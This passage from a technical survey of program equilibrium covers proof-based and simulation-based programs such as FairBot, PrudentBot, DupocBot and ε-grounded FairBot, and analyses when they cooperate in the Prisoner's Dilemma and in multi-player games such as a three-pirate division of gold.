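The argument does not depend on cooperation being the better outcome. CupodBot is FairBot with the two actions exchanged, so by the same reasoning two CupodBots defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to determine what happens when DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, meets CupodBot. In their proof system, exchanging the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging the actions also turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never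 cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left this problem open.

A simpler relative of FairBot, which doesn't need Löb's theorem, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against an exact copy, the proof is trivial because both halves of the implication are the same statement. Oesterheld explained to Filan that the proof is nearly as easy against a copy with extra spaces or a reordered condition, because it only requires showing that the changes don't affect the output.

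### Limits on proof length

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, so FairBot as described is not a program. Critch studied a version that searches through every text of up to k characters and defects if none of them is a suitable proof. At first, this limit seems to rule out cooperation, because each program appears to need a proof about the other's search for a proof about its own search, and so on, until the characters run out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether two such programs would cooperate, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

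Two copies of FairBot cooperate once k, their limit on proof length, is large enough. Critch proved this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose S proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then, provided f grows fast enough, S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. With an efficient way of encoding proofs, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate, and f(k) = k.

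The regress does not use up the limit because a single proof of fixed length covers all large values of k. A proof about one particular k needs only a few more lines that mention k, and writing k takes about as many characters as it has digits. When k is large, the number of digits is much smaller than k itself, so the finished proof easily fits within the limit.

Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs. Two programs cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, each allows some extra proof length for opponents with longer code, and both have a high enough limit on proof length. The two limits need not be equal. If proofs are encoded efficiently, an allowance of more than six times the square of the length of the opponent's code would be enough.

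These results apply to any proof system that meets certain efficiency conditions. Duclaux and colleagues specified one system completely and used the proof checker Lean to confirm that DupocBot cooperates with itself for every sufficiently large k. AI agents wrote most of their formalisation, which runs to about 159,000 lines. They proved theorems about what the programs would do because running the search would take far too long.

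Proof-based programs also respond to behaviour only as far as they can prove things about it. CupodTrollBot cooperates with everything except CupodBot, so it cooperates with DupocBot just as CooperateBot does. DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot but may well defect against CupodTrollBot, because CupodTrollBot cooperates only after failing to find a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. To predict that cooperation, DupocBot needs a proof that a search of length k fails, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can take more than k characters. Whether it does here depends on an open problem in logic.

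The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* observes that several people have written FairBot's rule in different but provably equivalent forms, which is encouraging if programmers are to work independently. But a comment on the post describes a variant that cooperates if it can prove that a *proof* of the opponent's cooperation exists. If the axioms are sound, this test succeeds exactly when FairBot's test succeeds on the same statement. Yet PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, cooperates with FairBot and defects against the variant. Both FairBot and the variant defect against DefectBot, but PrudentBot's axioms are too weak to prove this about the variant.

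Cooper and colleagues point out the more practical difficulty that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Filan and Oesterheld both read the proofs partly as a metaphor for players who have good reasons for their beliefs about each other. The results above do not show whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

### Running the opponent's program

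It seems more natural to find out what a program does by running it. A player could submit a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its action. This works against DefectBot and CooperateBot, but two such programs would run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a small change, which gives the ε-grounded FairBot:

> With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program as its input, and copy its action.

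When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. But each run has a probability ε of cooperating immediately and ending the chain. The probability that the chain continues past n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. On average the chain has 1/ε runs, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that action, and so on back to the first. Both programs therefore always cooperate, even if their source texts differ.

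Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's immediate cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking at the previous round.

To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose that player 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot and player 1 submits a program that cooperates against it with probability p. Player 2's program cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it copies a run of player 1's program, which cooperates with probability p. In total, it cooperates with probability

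ε + (1 − ε)p.

Player 1 gets 3 whenever player 2's program cooperates, and 1 whenever its own program defects. Its average payoff is therefore

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, the payoff rises with p, so player 1 does best by always cooperating, which gives 3. Another ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates here, so the pair is an equilibrium. At ε = 2/3, player 1 gets 3 whatever it does. Above 2/3, player 2's program cooperates unconditionally so often that DefectBot earns more than 3. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) states the result for two programs with different values of ε. Both values must be at most 2/3, and only one has to be positive, since one program that sometimes stops is enough to end the chain. He also shows that the ε-grounded program cooperates with the proof-based FairBot.

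Unlike the proof-based FairBot, this program lets DefectBot exploit it slightly. DefectBot earns 1 + 3ε, or 1.15 if ε is 0.05. But the program is easy to write and works without analysing the opponent's code, so it can play against a neural network that it can run. However, it sustains a narrower range of payoffs than copy-checking does.

If the opponent's program never halts, however, the ε-grounded FairBot usually never halts either, so the rules of the game have to exclude such programs or assign them a default action. Time limits can also prevent cooperation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent, copies its action, and defects if the run takes too long. Suppose BudgetBot's limit leaves time for 50 runs of an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05. The chain of runs is longer than that with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, and BudgetBot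 then defects against a program that would have cooperated. A higher ε would shorten the chain but make the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with DefectBot more often.

Filan found this long exchange of calls somewhat wasteful, since its result is never in doubt. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the answer. For two ε-grounded FairBots, the pattern is that every chain ends in cooperation and every run but the last just passes that result along.

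### When the output is sometimes wrong

Both FairBots tolerate differences in how people write code, but not necessarily errors in what the code does. The small mistakes in the previous section were about which program to submit. Suppose now that both players submit the program they intended, an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05, but that every run, simulated or final, has a 1 per cent chance of outputting the opposite action.

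Let x be the probability that a run outputs Cooperate, and δ the probability of an error. Before any error, the program selects Cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, because it either cooperates outright or copies a run that outputs Cooperate with probability x. An error turns δ of these cases into Defect and the same fraction of the remaining cases into Cooperate. So x must satisfy

x = δ + (1 − 2δ)[ε + (1 − ε)x],

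which gives

x = [δ + (1 − 2δ)ε] / [1 − (1 − 2δ)(1 − ε)] = 0.059 / 0.069 ≈ 0.86.

An error rate of 1 per cent therefore makes each program defect more than 14 per cent of the time, and lowers each player's average payoff from 3 to about 2.71. Errors accumulate because the chain averages 20 runs, and an error in any of them passes up the chain unless another error reverses it. If only the final outputs were subject to error, each program would cooperate 99 per cent of the time.

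Two identical CliqueBots also cooperate 99 per cent of the time, because they compare source texts and never run each other. The proof-based FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself equally often if it searches for a proof that its opponent selects Cooperate before any error. If it searches instead for a proof that the opponent's final output is Cooperate, it almost always defects, because no such proof exists.

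Raising ε shortens the chain, which reduces the damage. With ε = 0.5 the programs cooperate 98 per cent of the time, and with ε = 0.01 only 66 per cent. But at ε = 0.5, DefectBot earns 2.5 even without errors, which leaves little incentive to cooperate. Making the program more forgiving, so that it sometimes cooperates after seeing a simulated defection, changes its probability of cooperating in exactly the same way as raising ε and so involves the same trade-off.

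Errors also destroy the equilibrium. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, CooperateBot outputs Cooperate 99 per cent of the time and receives cooperation about 98 per cent of the time, earning an average of 2.95. Another ε-grounded FairBot would earn only 2.71, because it sometimes passes on a simulated error and CooperateBot never does. Yet if one player switches to CooperateBot, the other does best with DefectBot. Both results hold for any small error rate above zero, as long as ε is below 2/3. Without errors, both CooperateBot and the ε-grounded FairBot earn exactly 3 against the ε-grounded FairBot, and even the slightest error breaks this tie. The CliqueBot equilibrium survives because it is strict. Copy-checking therefore withstands output errors better than the ε-grounded FairBot does, although it is more fragile when the program text varies.

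### An intuition without a definition

Robustness in this literature is still an intuitive notion, not a formal solution concept, as Oesterheld told Filan in February 2026. This is also true of his own "robust program equilibrium", although the name suggests a formal concept.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which differences between programs should be harmless. An extra space clearly should be, but Oesterheld was less sure about an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time. CliqueBot defects against this opponent, and so does a proof-based FairBot that requires certain cooperation. The ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 cooperates with it about 95 per cent of the time, so the opponent averages a payoff of 2.91, slightly less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. This proportionate response seems the most sensible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but how severely to punish a small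 deviation depends on the game, and the idea of responding to behaviour doesn't provide a general rule.

The case for responding to behaviour assumes that players write their programs independently, perhaps at different times, and cannot agree on a text. If they can agree, one can send the other a copy-checking program and ask for the same in return, which is simpler and works at least as well. But even players who write independently have to expect the same behaviour from each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious choice, but there is no similar reason to expect the bargain in which one player cooperates 60 per cent of the time. Two programs that require different bargains will fail to reach agreement however well they analyse each other.

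Requiring programs to respond to behaviour also does not rule out bad outcomes. Mutual defection by DefectBots is still an equilibrium, since DefectBot treats every opponent alike. The Harm game has a worse one. Suppose that player 2's program always plays Harm, while player 1's program runs its opponent and plays Defect if the opponent plays Harm, and Harm otherwise. Player 1 then gets −2 and player 2 gets −1. Player 1 cannot do better against constant Harm. If player 2 switches to a program that never plays Harm, player 1's program plays Harm and player 2 gets at most −2. Mixing Harm with other actions gives player 2 a payoff in between. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, and it remains one if the spacing of either program changes. Two authors who had never spoken would be very unlikely to write this pair, but the requirement to treat like behaviour alike does not take their independence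 into account.

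## Which outcomes survive if programs may only run each other

A stricter rule allows a program to learn about its opponents only by running them. Because this rule has an exact definition, we can ask which outcomes it removes. Cooper and colleagues require the equilibrium programs to obey the rule but let a player who deviates submit any program that halts. The rule can therefore remove program equilibria but cannot add any, which makes it a refinement.

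### What counts as only running a program

To run an opponent's program, a player has to supply opponents for it to play against. A *simulation-based program* supplies only programs that are in the game or are themselves simulation-based. This definition is recursive and starts from programs such as DefectBot, which qualifies because it ignores its opponents. A program that runs its opponent against DefectBot therefore qualifies too, as does a program that runs its opponent against that one. The ε-grounded FairBot also qualifies, because it only runs the programs in the game against each other.

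Without the condition on the supplied opponents, programs could compare source texts indirectly. Suppose player 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot, and player 1's program runs it against a tester that cooperates only if its opponent's text contains no stray spaces. FairBot will usually run the tester against FairBot and copy the result. Player 1's program can then detect a stray space in FairBot's text from FairBot's action, just by running FairBot. The recursive definition excludes this because the tester reads text and so is not simulation-based.

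### Making all the simulations stop

The original ε-grounded programs run one opponent, which is enough for two players. With three players, the obvious extension is to run both opponents. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so new simulations start faster than old ones finish. Let h be the probability that a run halts. It either stops immediately or starts two runs that must both halt, so

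h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε), and the smaller one is correct. With ε = 0.05, h is 1/19, so the programs would fail to halt about 95 per cent of the time.

A program could instead run one opponent chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this sustains cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everybody and it does not matter who defected first. This method fails when the punishment must target a particular player. In their example, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can move 3 from either of them to the other. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. If player 3 defects in return, player 2 loses only 3, so player 1 must also punish player 2 to make defection unprofitable. But if player 1 runs only player 3's program and it defects, player 1 cannot tell whether player 3 defected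 first or was retaliating against player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by controlling the random numbers. They treat a program that randomises as a deterministic program that receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the program can choose its list. Their generalised ε-grounded program works as follows:

1. Find the first number on the list that is below ε, and let T be the number of entries before it.
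2. If T = 0, choose an action immediately.
3. Otherwise, run every program in the game, including this one, on the list with its first T entries removed, then with T − 1 removed, and so on down to one.
4. Treat the results as a record of T rounds of play, and choose an action for round T + 1.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, so that T = 3. The program first runs everyone on the list starting at 0.02, where they all act immediately. It then runs them on the list starting at 0.88, where they have a record of one round, and on the list starting at 0.31, where they have a record of two. It now has a record of three rounds and chooses its own action for the fourth. Every simulation stops at the same 0.02, however many programs are in the game.

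The number of runs still grows exponentially with T, but most of them are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse results, they need only one run per player per round, and the expected running time is finite.

These programs can also respond to the whole record, whereas Oesterheld's original construction could respond only to the opponent's latest action. For example, they can cooperate until somebody defects and then punish that player forever.

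### The corresponding repeated game

If all the programs receive the same list, perhaps from a public source, their simulations produce the same record. The program game then corresponds to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The players' real actions are those of the final round, and the earlier rounds are only simulated.

The final round is round t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If a player averages uₜ in round t when the game gets that far, its payoff in the program game is

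Σ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ uₜ, summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

The repeated game reaches round t with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, so this sum is ε times the player's expected total payoff in that game. A change of strategy therefore raises the player's payoff in one game exactly when it does so in the other. Cooper and colleagues prove the correspondence when all players but one use generalised programs with the same ε, and the remaining player uses any program that halts. A deviating program cannot behave well in simulations and badly in the real game, because a shortened list contains no information about how many entries came before it.

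*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) obtains the same correspondence in a different setting. The players jointly observe a simulation of their own interaction, in which the simulated players may observe a further simulation, and so on. Cooper and colleagues describe their own programs as roughly a way to do this without a central simulator.

The folk theorem for repeated games now carries over. A payoff profile is *strictly individually rational* if it gives every player more than that player's minimax value.

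**Theorem (shared randomness).** Every strictly individually rational payoff profile that a joint lottery over outcomes can produce results from an equilibrium of generalised ε-grounded programs, if ε is small enough.

With shared randomness, the refinement removes almost no outcomes. The theorem does not cover profiles that give some player exactly its minimax value, but some of those survive too, including mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The bargain in which one player cooperates 60 per cent of the time and the Harm equilibrium at −1.5 both survive. The programs produce such mixtures by following a fixed schedule of actions from round to round, with the mixing due to uncertainty about which round is real. Any departure from the schedule is therefore obvious from the record.

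The proof also requires programs to punish opponents that use private random numbers during normal play, since other programs could not reproduce those choices in simulation. Filan thought this might be hard to coordinate on, because players could regard their private randomness as their own business. Oesterheld agreed the point was reasonable and discussed a player who must choose a password. If the player chooses it using public random numbers, everyone can predict the password, and only the threat of punishment keeps others from using it.

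The players must also agree on the source of the random numbers and on ε. If their values of ε differ, the programs still halt, but they no longer correspond to a simple repeated game. Players without a public source could each put a random seed in their program and have the programs combine the seeds, much as in the joint lottery of Kalai and colleagues. However, the programs would then have to read part of each other's text. A finite seed also limits the length of the record, and reaching that limit would prove to a program that it was not in a simulation, so it could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make this hard to exploit, but leave the question open.

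### Private randomness and the three pirates

Without a shared source, each program passes its own private list to the programs it runs. The simulations still halt, but each player simulates a different history. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of two players who both simulate a third, Alice. One may see her defect while the other sees her cooperate, and neither result depends on what Alice will do in the real game. The two players may therefore fail to punish her together.

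Cooper and colleagues show how much this matters with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- Otherwise, if anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, or the only defector gets 14. Everyone else gets 0, and the remaining gold falls into the sea.
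- Otherwise, everyone gets 10, except that a pirate who hires a lawyer gets 9.

If all three pirates cooperate, they get 10 each. Any two can hold the third to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so the even split is strictly individually rational.

With shared randomness, the pirates can sustain cooperation by cooperating until somebody defects and hiring lawyers from then on. A pirate gains at most 4 if its first defection falls in the real round, and loses at least 1 if it falls in an earlier, simulated round. The second case is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the first, so a pirate does not gain on average by defecting if ε is at most 1/5.

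Now suppose the lists are private and all three pirates submit generalised ε-grounded programs that cooperate with each other. Pirate 1 switches to a program that looks at the number right after the one that stops the simulations. The program defects if this number is below 3/4 and cooperates otherwise.

Shortening a list removes entries only from the front, so pirate 1's program reads the same number in every simulation that pirate 2 runs. Pirate 2 therefore sees pirate 1 either defect in every round or cooperate in every round. With probability 1/4, pirate 2 sees only cooperation, as it would in equilibrium, and so it cooperates. The same is true of pirate 3, independently of what pirate 2 sees and what pirate 1 really does.

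What can pirates 2 and 3 do when they see pirate 1 defect? Suppose they hire lawyers. Both do so with probability at most 9/16, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise there is at most one lawyer, and pirate 1 gets 14 when it defects and 10 when it cooperates, an average of 13. Its overall average is at least

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75.

Suppose instead that they defect. Pirate 1 comes first in numerical order, so it still gets 14 whenever it defects. When it cooperates, it gets 10 if both of the others cooperate, which happens with probability at least 1/16. It therefore averages at least

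(3/4) × 14 + (1/4) × (1/16) × 10 ≈ 10.66.

Combining these two responses never works better than using the more effective one alone. Pirate 1 gets more than 10 in every case, so the even split is not an equilibrium of these programs.

Any probability from about 0.70 to 0.88 would work in place of 3/4. The others could deter pirate 1 by defecting if it defected less often than this, and both would hire lawyers too reliably if it defected more often.

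More sophisticated simulation-based programs cannot sustain the even split either. A program's depth is the length of its longest chain of nested simulations, which depends on its random numbers. If a pirate defects only when its own program has depth d or more, another pirate can detect this only when the second pirate's program has depth d + 1 or more. Let d be the largest number for which pirate 1's program has depth at least d with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects exactly when its program has depth at least d.

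Call the probability of this defection p. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 gets at least (3/4) × 14 = 10.5, so they have to hire lawyers instead. Even if pirate 3 always detects the deviation, pirate 1 gains 4 when it defects and pirate 2 misses it, and loses 1 when pirate 2 detects it. If pirate 2 detects it with probability s, deterrence requires

4p(1 − s) ≤ s, or s ≥ 4p/(4p + 1).

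Since p is at least 3/4, so is s. Pirate 2's program must therefore have depth d + 1 or more at least three quarters of the time. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program must have depth d + 2 or more at least three quarters of the time to deter pirate 2. This contradicts the choice of d, so either pirate 1 or pirate 2 can gain by deviating. The argument assumes only that programs do not punish each other by refusing to halt.

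The full folk theorem therefore fails for simulation-based programs without shared randomness. Copy-checking programs can sustain the even split without any randomness at all.

### When payoffs add up

Private randomness makes punishment unreliable in a three-player game where it takes two players to punish the third. If one player's program defects with probability q, each of the other two programs can detect this with probability about q, but because their random draws are independent, both detect it with probability only about q². Punishment is more reliable when each player can inflict part of it alone.

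This is always possible when payoffs are *additively separable*, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action. Average payoffs then depend on how often each player takes each action, but not on which actions coincide, so it does not matter that the players simulate different histories. Cooper and colleagues therefore recover a folk theorem: every strictly individually rational payoff profile that the players can produce by randomising separately survives.

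The game in which player 1 can transfer 3 units of payoff between the other two players is of this kind. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q in expectation. Players 1 and 3 each detect this with probability at least q(1 − ε), and each then lowers player 2's payoff by 3. Player 2's expected loss is therefore at least 6q(1 − ε), which exceeds its gain if ε is below 1/6.

The Harm game is also additively separable, since each action changes the two players' payoffs by fixed amounts. The Harm equilibrium therefore survives, because its payoff of −1.5 is above the minimax value of −2.

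A simple pair of programs gives each player very close to −1.5. Both play Harm in odd rounds and Defect in even rounds, and if either player departs from this schedule, the other plays Harm in every later round. With ε = 0.05, the real round is odd about 51 per cent of the time, so each player averages about −1.56. A slightly different schedule gives exactly −1.5. A player who submits DefectBot instead gets −2, because the opponent plays Harm in the first round as scheduled and in every later round as punishment. No other deviation raises a player's payoff either. The programs never compare texts and need no shared randomness.

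### More samples and open questions

Private randomness can remove good outcomes even with two players. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2, which doubles the money. Player 2 can then keep all 6 dollars or return 4. If player 2 returns 4, player 1 ends up with 4 dollars and player 2 with 2. Both are better off than if player 1 had kept the money, which would leave player 1 with 3 dollars and player 2 with nothing.

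Suppose that player 2 keeps everything with probability q, and player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if that run returns 4. Player 2 then averages

(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q²,

which is more than 2 for any q between 0 and 1/2. Cooper and colleagues prove that no pair of generalised ε-grounded programs with private randomness can sustain this exchange.

A different pair of simulation-based programs can. Player 2 submits a program that always returns 4 and never simulates anyone. Player 1's program runs it twice on independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return 4. If player 2 now keeps everything with probability q, it averages

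(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is below 2 for every q above 0. The second sample is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But this depends on player 2's program not running player 1's. If both programs took two independent samples of each other, the simulations would multiply as they did with three players.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) finds a related limit when a player can simulate another's mixed strategy but not predict its random choices. In games of trust, this ability does not always benefit both players, though it can if the simulating player can vary how much it trusts the other.

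Researchers do not yet know exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can sustain without shared randomness. For generalised ε-grounded programs, Cooper and colleagues give a nearly exact test. These programs cannot sustain an outcome if some player can gain by deviating with some probability q when each of the others responds independently with probability q, and they can sustain it if every such deviation lowers that player's payoff by at least some fixed multiple of q. For simulation-based programs in general, Cooper and colleagues have only a necessary condition, the one that rules out the pirates' even split. They sketch programs that sample early rounds many times, but only conjecture what these could achieve. With two players, the necessary condition allows every strictly individually rational outcome that is efficient in a suitably strong sense, but it is not known whether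 simulation-based programs can sustain them all.

### Detection, not quality

Every Nash equilibrium of the base game survives this refinement, because the players can submit programs that ignore their opponents and play that equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the pirates game, all three pirates defect. Pirates 1 and 2 get 14 each, pirate 3 gets nothing whatever it does, and two gold pieces end up in the sea. This outcome survives without shared randomness, but the even split doesn't. A public source of random numbers makes the even split sustainable again without changing the game's payoffs.

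The refinement therefore sorts outcomes by how reliably players can detect and punish deviations, regardless of whether the outcomes are fair or efficient. That makes it a useful guide to what players can achieve when they cannot interpret each other's code, as with large neural networks. It is much less convincing as a standard of rationality, because pirates who can read and compare programs have a good reason to do so when each could earn 10.

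## Cooperating with other cooperators and exploiting unconditional ones

Players who want to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without first agreeing on a program text can choose between several programs. One player might submit the proof-based FairBot and the other the ε-grounded FairBot. Each cooperates with copies of itself, but that is of little use if they defect against each other. It therefore seems reasonable to require that a program cooperate with other well-designed cooperators, whatever method they use. It also seems reasonable to require that it defect against opponents that would cooperate anyway, but the two requirements are hard to combine.

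### When the players choose different programs

Oesterheld tested CliqueBot and four more flexible programs against one another. The four are the proof-based FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent") is the simpler relative of FairBot that needs to prove only that implication. PrudentBot is a stricter FairBot that tries to exploit unconditional cooperators. CliqueBot defects against all four because their texts differ from its own, but the four all cooperate with one another, given suitable settings.

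CIMCIC and the ε-grounded FairBot are the easiest mixed pair to analyze. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's action, so this implication follows directly from its code. CIMCIC therefore finds the proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whether or not it copies.

The proof-based FairBot cooperates only if it can prove unconditionally that its opponent cooperates. Let G be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate with the proof-based FairBot.

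1. If G has a proof, the proof-based FairBot cooperates.
2. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, G is true, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies it.
3. So if G has a proof, G is true. Peano arithmetic can verify this from the two programs' code, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves G.

The proof-based FairBot finds a proof of G and cooperates, and its opponent cooperates too. Oesterheld says that playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of itself. The randomness causes no difficulty because he treats it as an endless string of random bits, and the proof only has to consider the strings that make the program cooperate outright and those that make it copy its opponent's action.

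These pairs are also equilibria, because both players get 3 and, as long as ε is at most 2/3, no opponent can average more than 3 against any of the four programs.

### Compatible sets

An illustrative definition, not an established solution concept, makes the requirement more precise. A set of programs is *compatible* if every pair from the set, including two copies of the same program, is a program equilibrium, and all these pairs give the players the same payoffs. A player who submits a program from a compatible set doesn't need to know which program from the set the other player will submit.

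Oesterheld's four flexible programs form a compatible set with payoffs of 3 each. A compatible set that includes CliqueBot can contain no other program. Two copies of CliqueBot get 3 each, so every other pair in the set would also have to get 3 each, which requires both programs to always cooperate. But CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

CooperateBot belongs to no compatible set because it is not in equilibrium with any program, including itself. The best response to CooperateBot is to defect, which yields 4, while cooperating yields only 3. But if the other player defects, CooperateBot gets 0, and its player would do better with DefectBot.

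For a program to cooperate in equilibrium, it must therefore also make defecting against it unprofitable. CooperateBot does not, although it satisfies the condition in Critch's theorem about pairs of different programs, since it cooperates whether or not it finds a proof.

A refinement that requires programs to belong to a large compatible set would reject CliqueBot but keep mutual cooperation, which other programs can sustain. It would also keep mutual defection, because the infinitely many programs that never cooperate form a compatible set with payoffs of 1 each. The refinement doesn't select for good outcomes because compatibility measures only how little the players need to know about each other's choice of program.

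### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone, as Critch, Dennis and Russell point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). But it defects against its own copies, and when it meets DupocBot, it cooperates and DupocBot defects. Many readers of the paper had expected CupodBot to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DupocBot.

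Critch and colleagues conjectured the outcome of that meeting but could not prove it. The conjecture follows from the symmetry between the two programs, but only if swapping the actions throughout a proof always gives another valid proof of the same length.

That is not guaranteed, because both programs use the same proof checker, and swapping Cooperate and Defect in the programs does not swap them in the checker. If the proof system represents Cooperate by 0 and Defect by 1, for example, a short proof that some program outputs 0 may have no equally short counterpart for a program that outputs 1. DupocBot's search could then succeed while CupodBot's fails, or the reverse.

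Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 by constructing a proof system without this asymmetry. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which, so the symbols are interchangeable in proofs. They also had to name programs inside proofs so that exchanging the symbols turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. The symmetry argument then works, and the conjecture is true for every proof-length limit k that the two programs share, with DupocBot getting 4 and CupodBot getting 0.

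CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects because their proof searches fail. Neither program's action can be proved in k characters or fewer.

CupodBot, like CooperateBot, is therefore in no equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least with this proof system. A best response to CupodBot must earn 4, as DupocBot does, which leaves CupodBot with 0. CupodBot's player would then do better by submitting DefectBot. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect can thus be exploited even by an opponent with the same reasoning power.

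A related program, DIMCID, has a sensible but misleading description. It defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues offered it as an easy exercise, with the answer that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent once its limit is high enough. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", since an implication with a false premise is true. DIMCID would then defect, so by Löb's theorem it defects regardless of what the opponent does.

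### How PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators

FairBot gets 3 from CooperateBot when it could get 4. Barasz and colleagues consider this its main shortcoming, and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds both of the following:

1. a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
2. a proof, in Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

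CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 4. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both checks, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. The first check ensures that no opponent can exploit PrudentBot.

Barasz and colleagues show that a program that provably cooperates with FairBot but exploits CooperateBot must consider how its opponent acts towards some third party, such as DefectBot. Suppose a program bases its choice only on what it can prove about the opponent's action towards itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, so the program has the same information about both opponents and must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

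The second check needs stronger axioms because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if it finds no proof in Peano arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot does not cooperate, so no such proof exists if Peano arithmetic is consistent. But an inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. A proof that FairBot defects must therefore rule out inconsistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the second check adds it as an assumption.

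Strengthening both checks by the same amount would not help. Whether PrudentBot defects against DefectBot would then depend on the consistency of the stronger system, which that system cannot prove, so PrudentBot would defect against its own copies.

Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot could cooperate with more opponents, at no risk, if it used a much stronger system for its second check. One further consistency assumption is enough for it to cooperate with the FairBot variant that looks for a proof that a proof exists. Players still need to choose their axioms with some care, as Filan remarked when discussing PrudentBot with Oesterheld. If a FairBot uses the stronger axioms to look for a proof of cooperation, PrudentBot cannot prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

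PrudentBot is harder to make work when proof length is limited. Critch and colleagues asked whether such a version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that allows k characters for each check. It defects against CooperateBot as intended, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with itself, DupocBot or CIMCIC. Its second check requires a proof that a search fails, so the answer depends on how long a proof must be to show, within a proof system, that the system contains no short contradiction. DupocBot's choice against CupodTrollBot depends on the same open problem.

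### Tests that reject good cooperators

The ε-grounded FairBot fails PrudentBot's second check because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the check to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 and the ε-grounded FairBot get 3 each. If θ is 0.96, PrudentBot defects and averages 1.15, while the ε-grounded FairBot averages 0.95.

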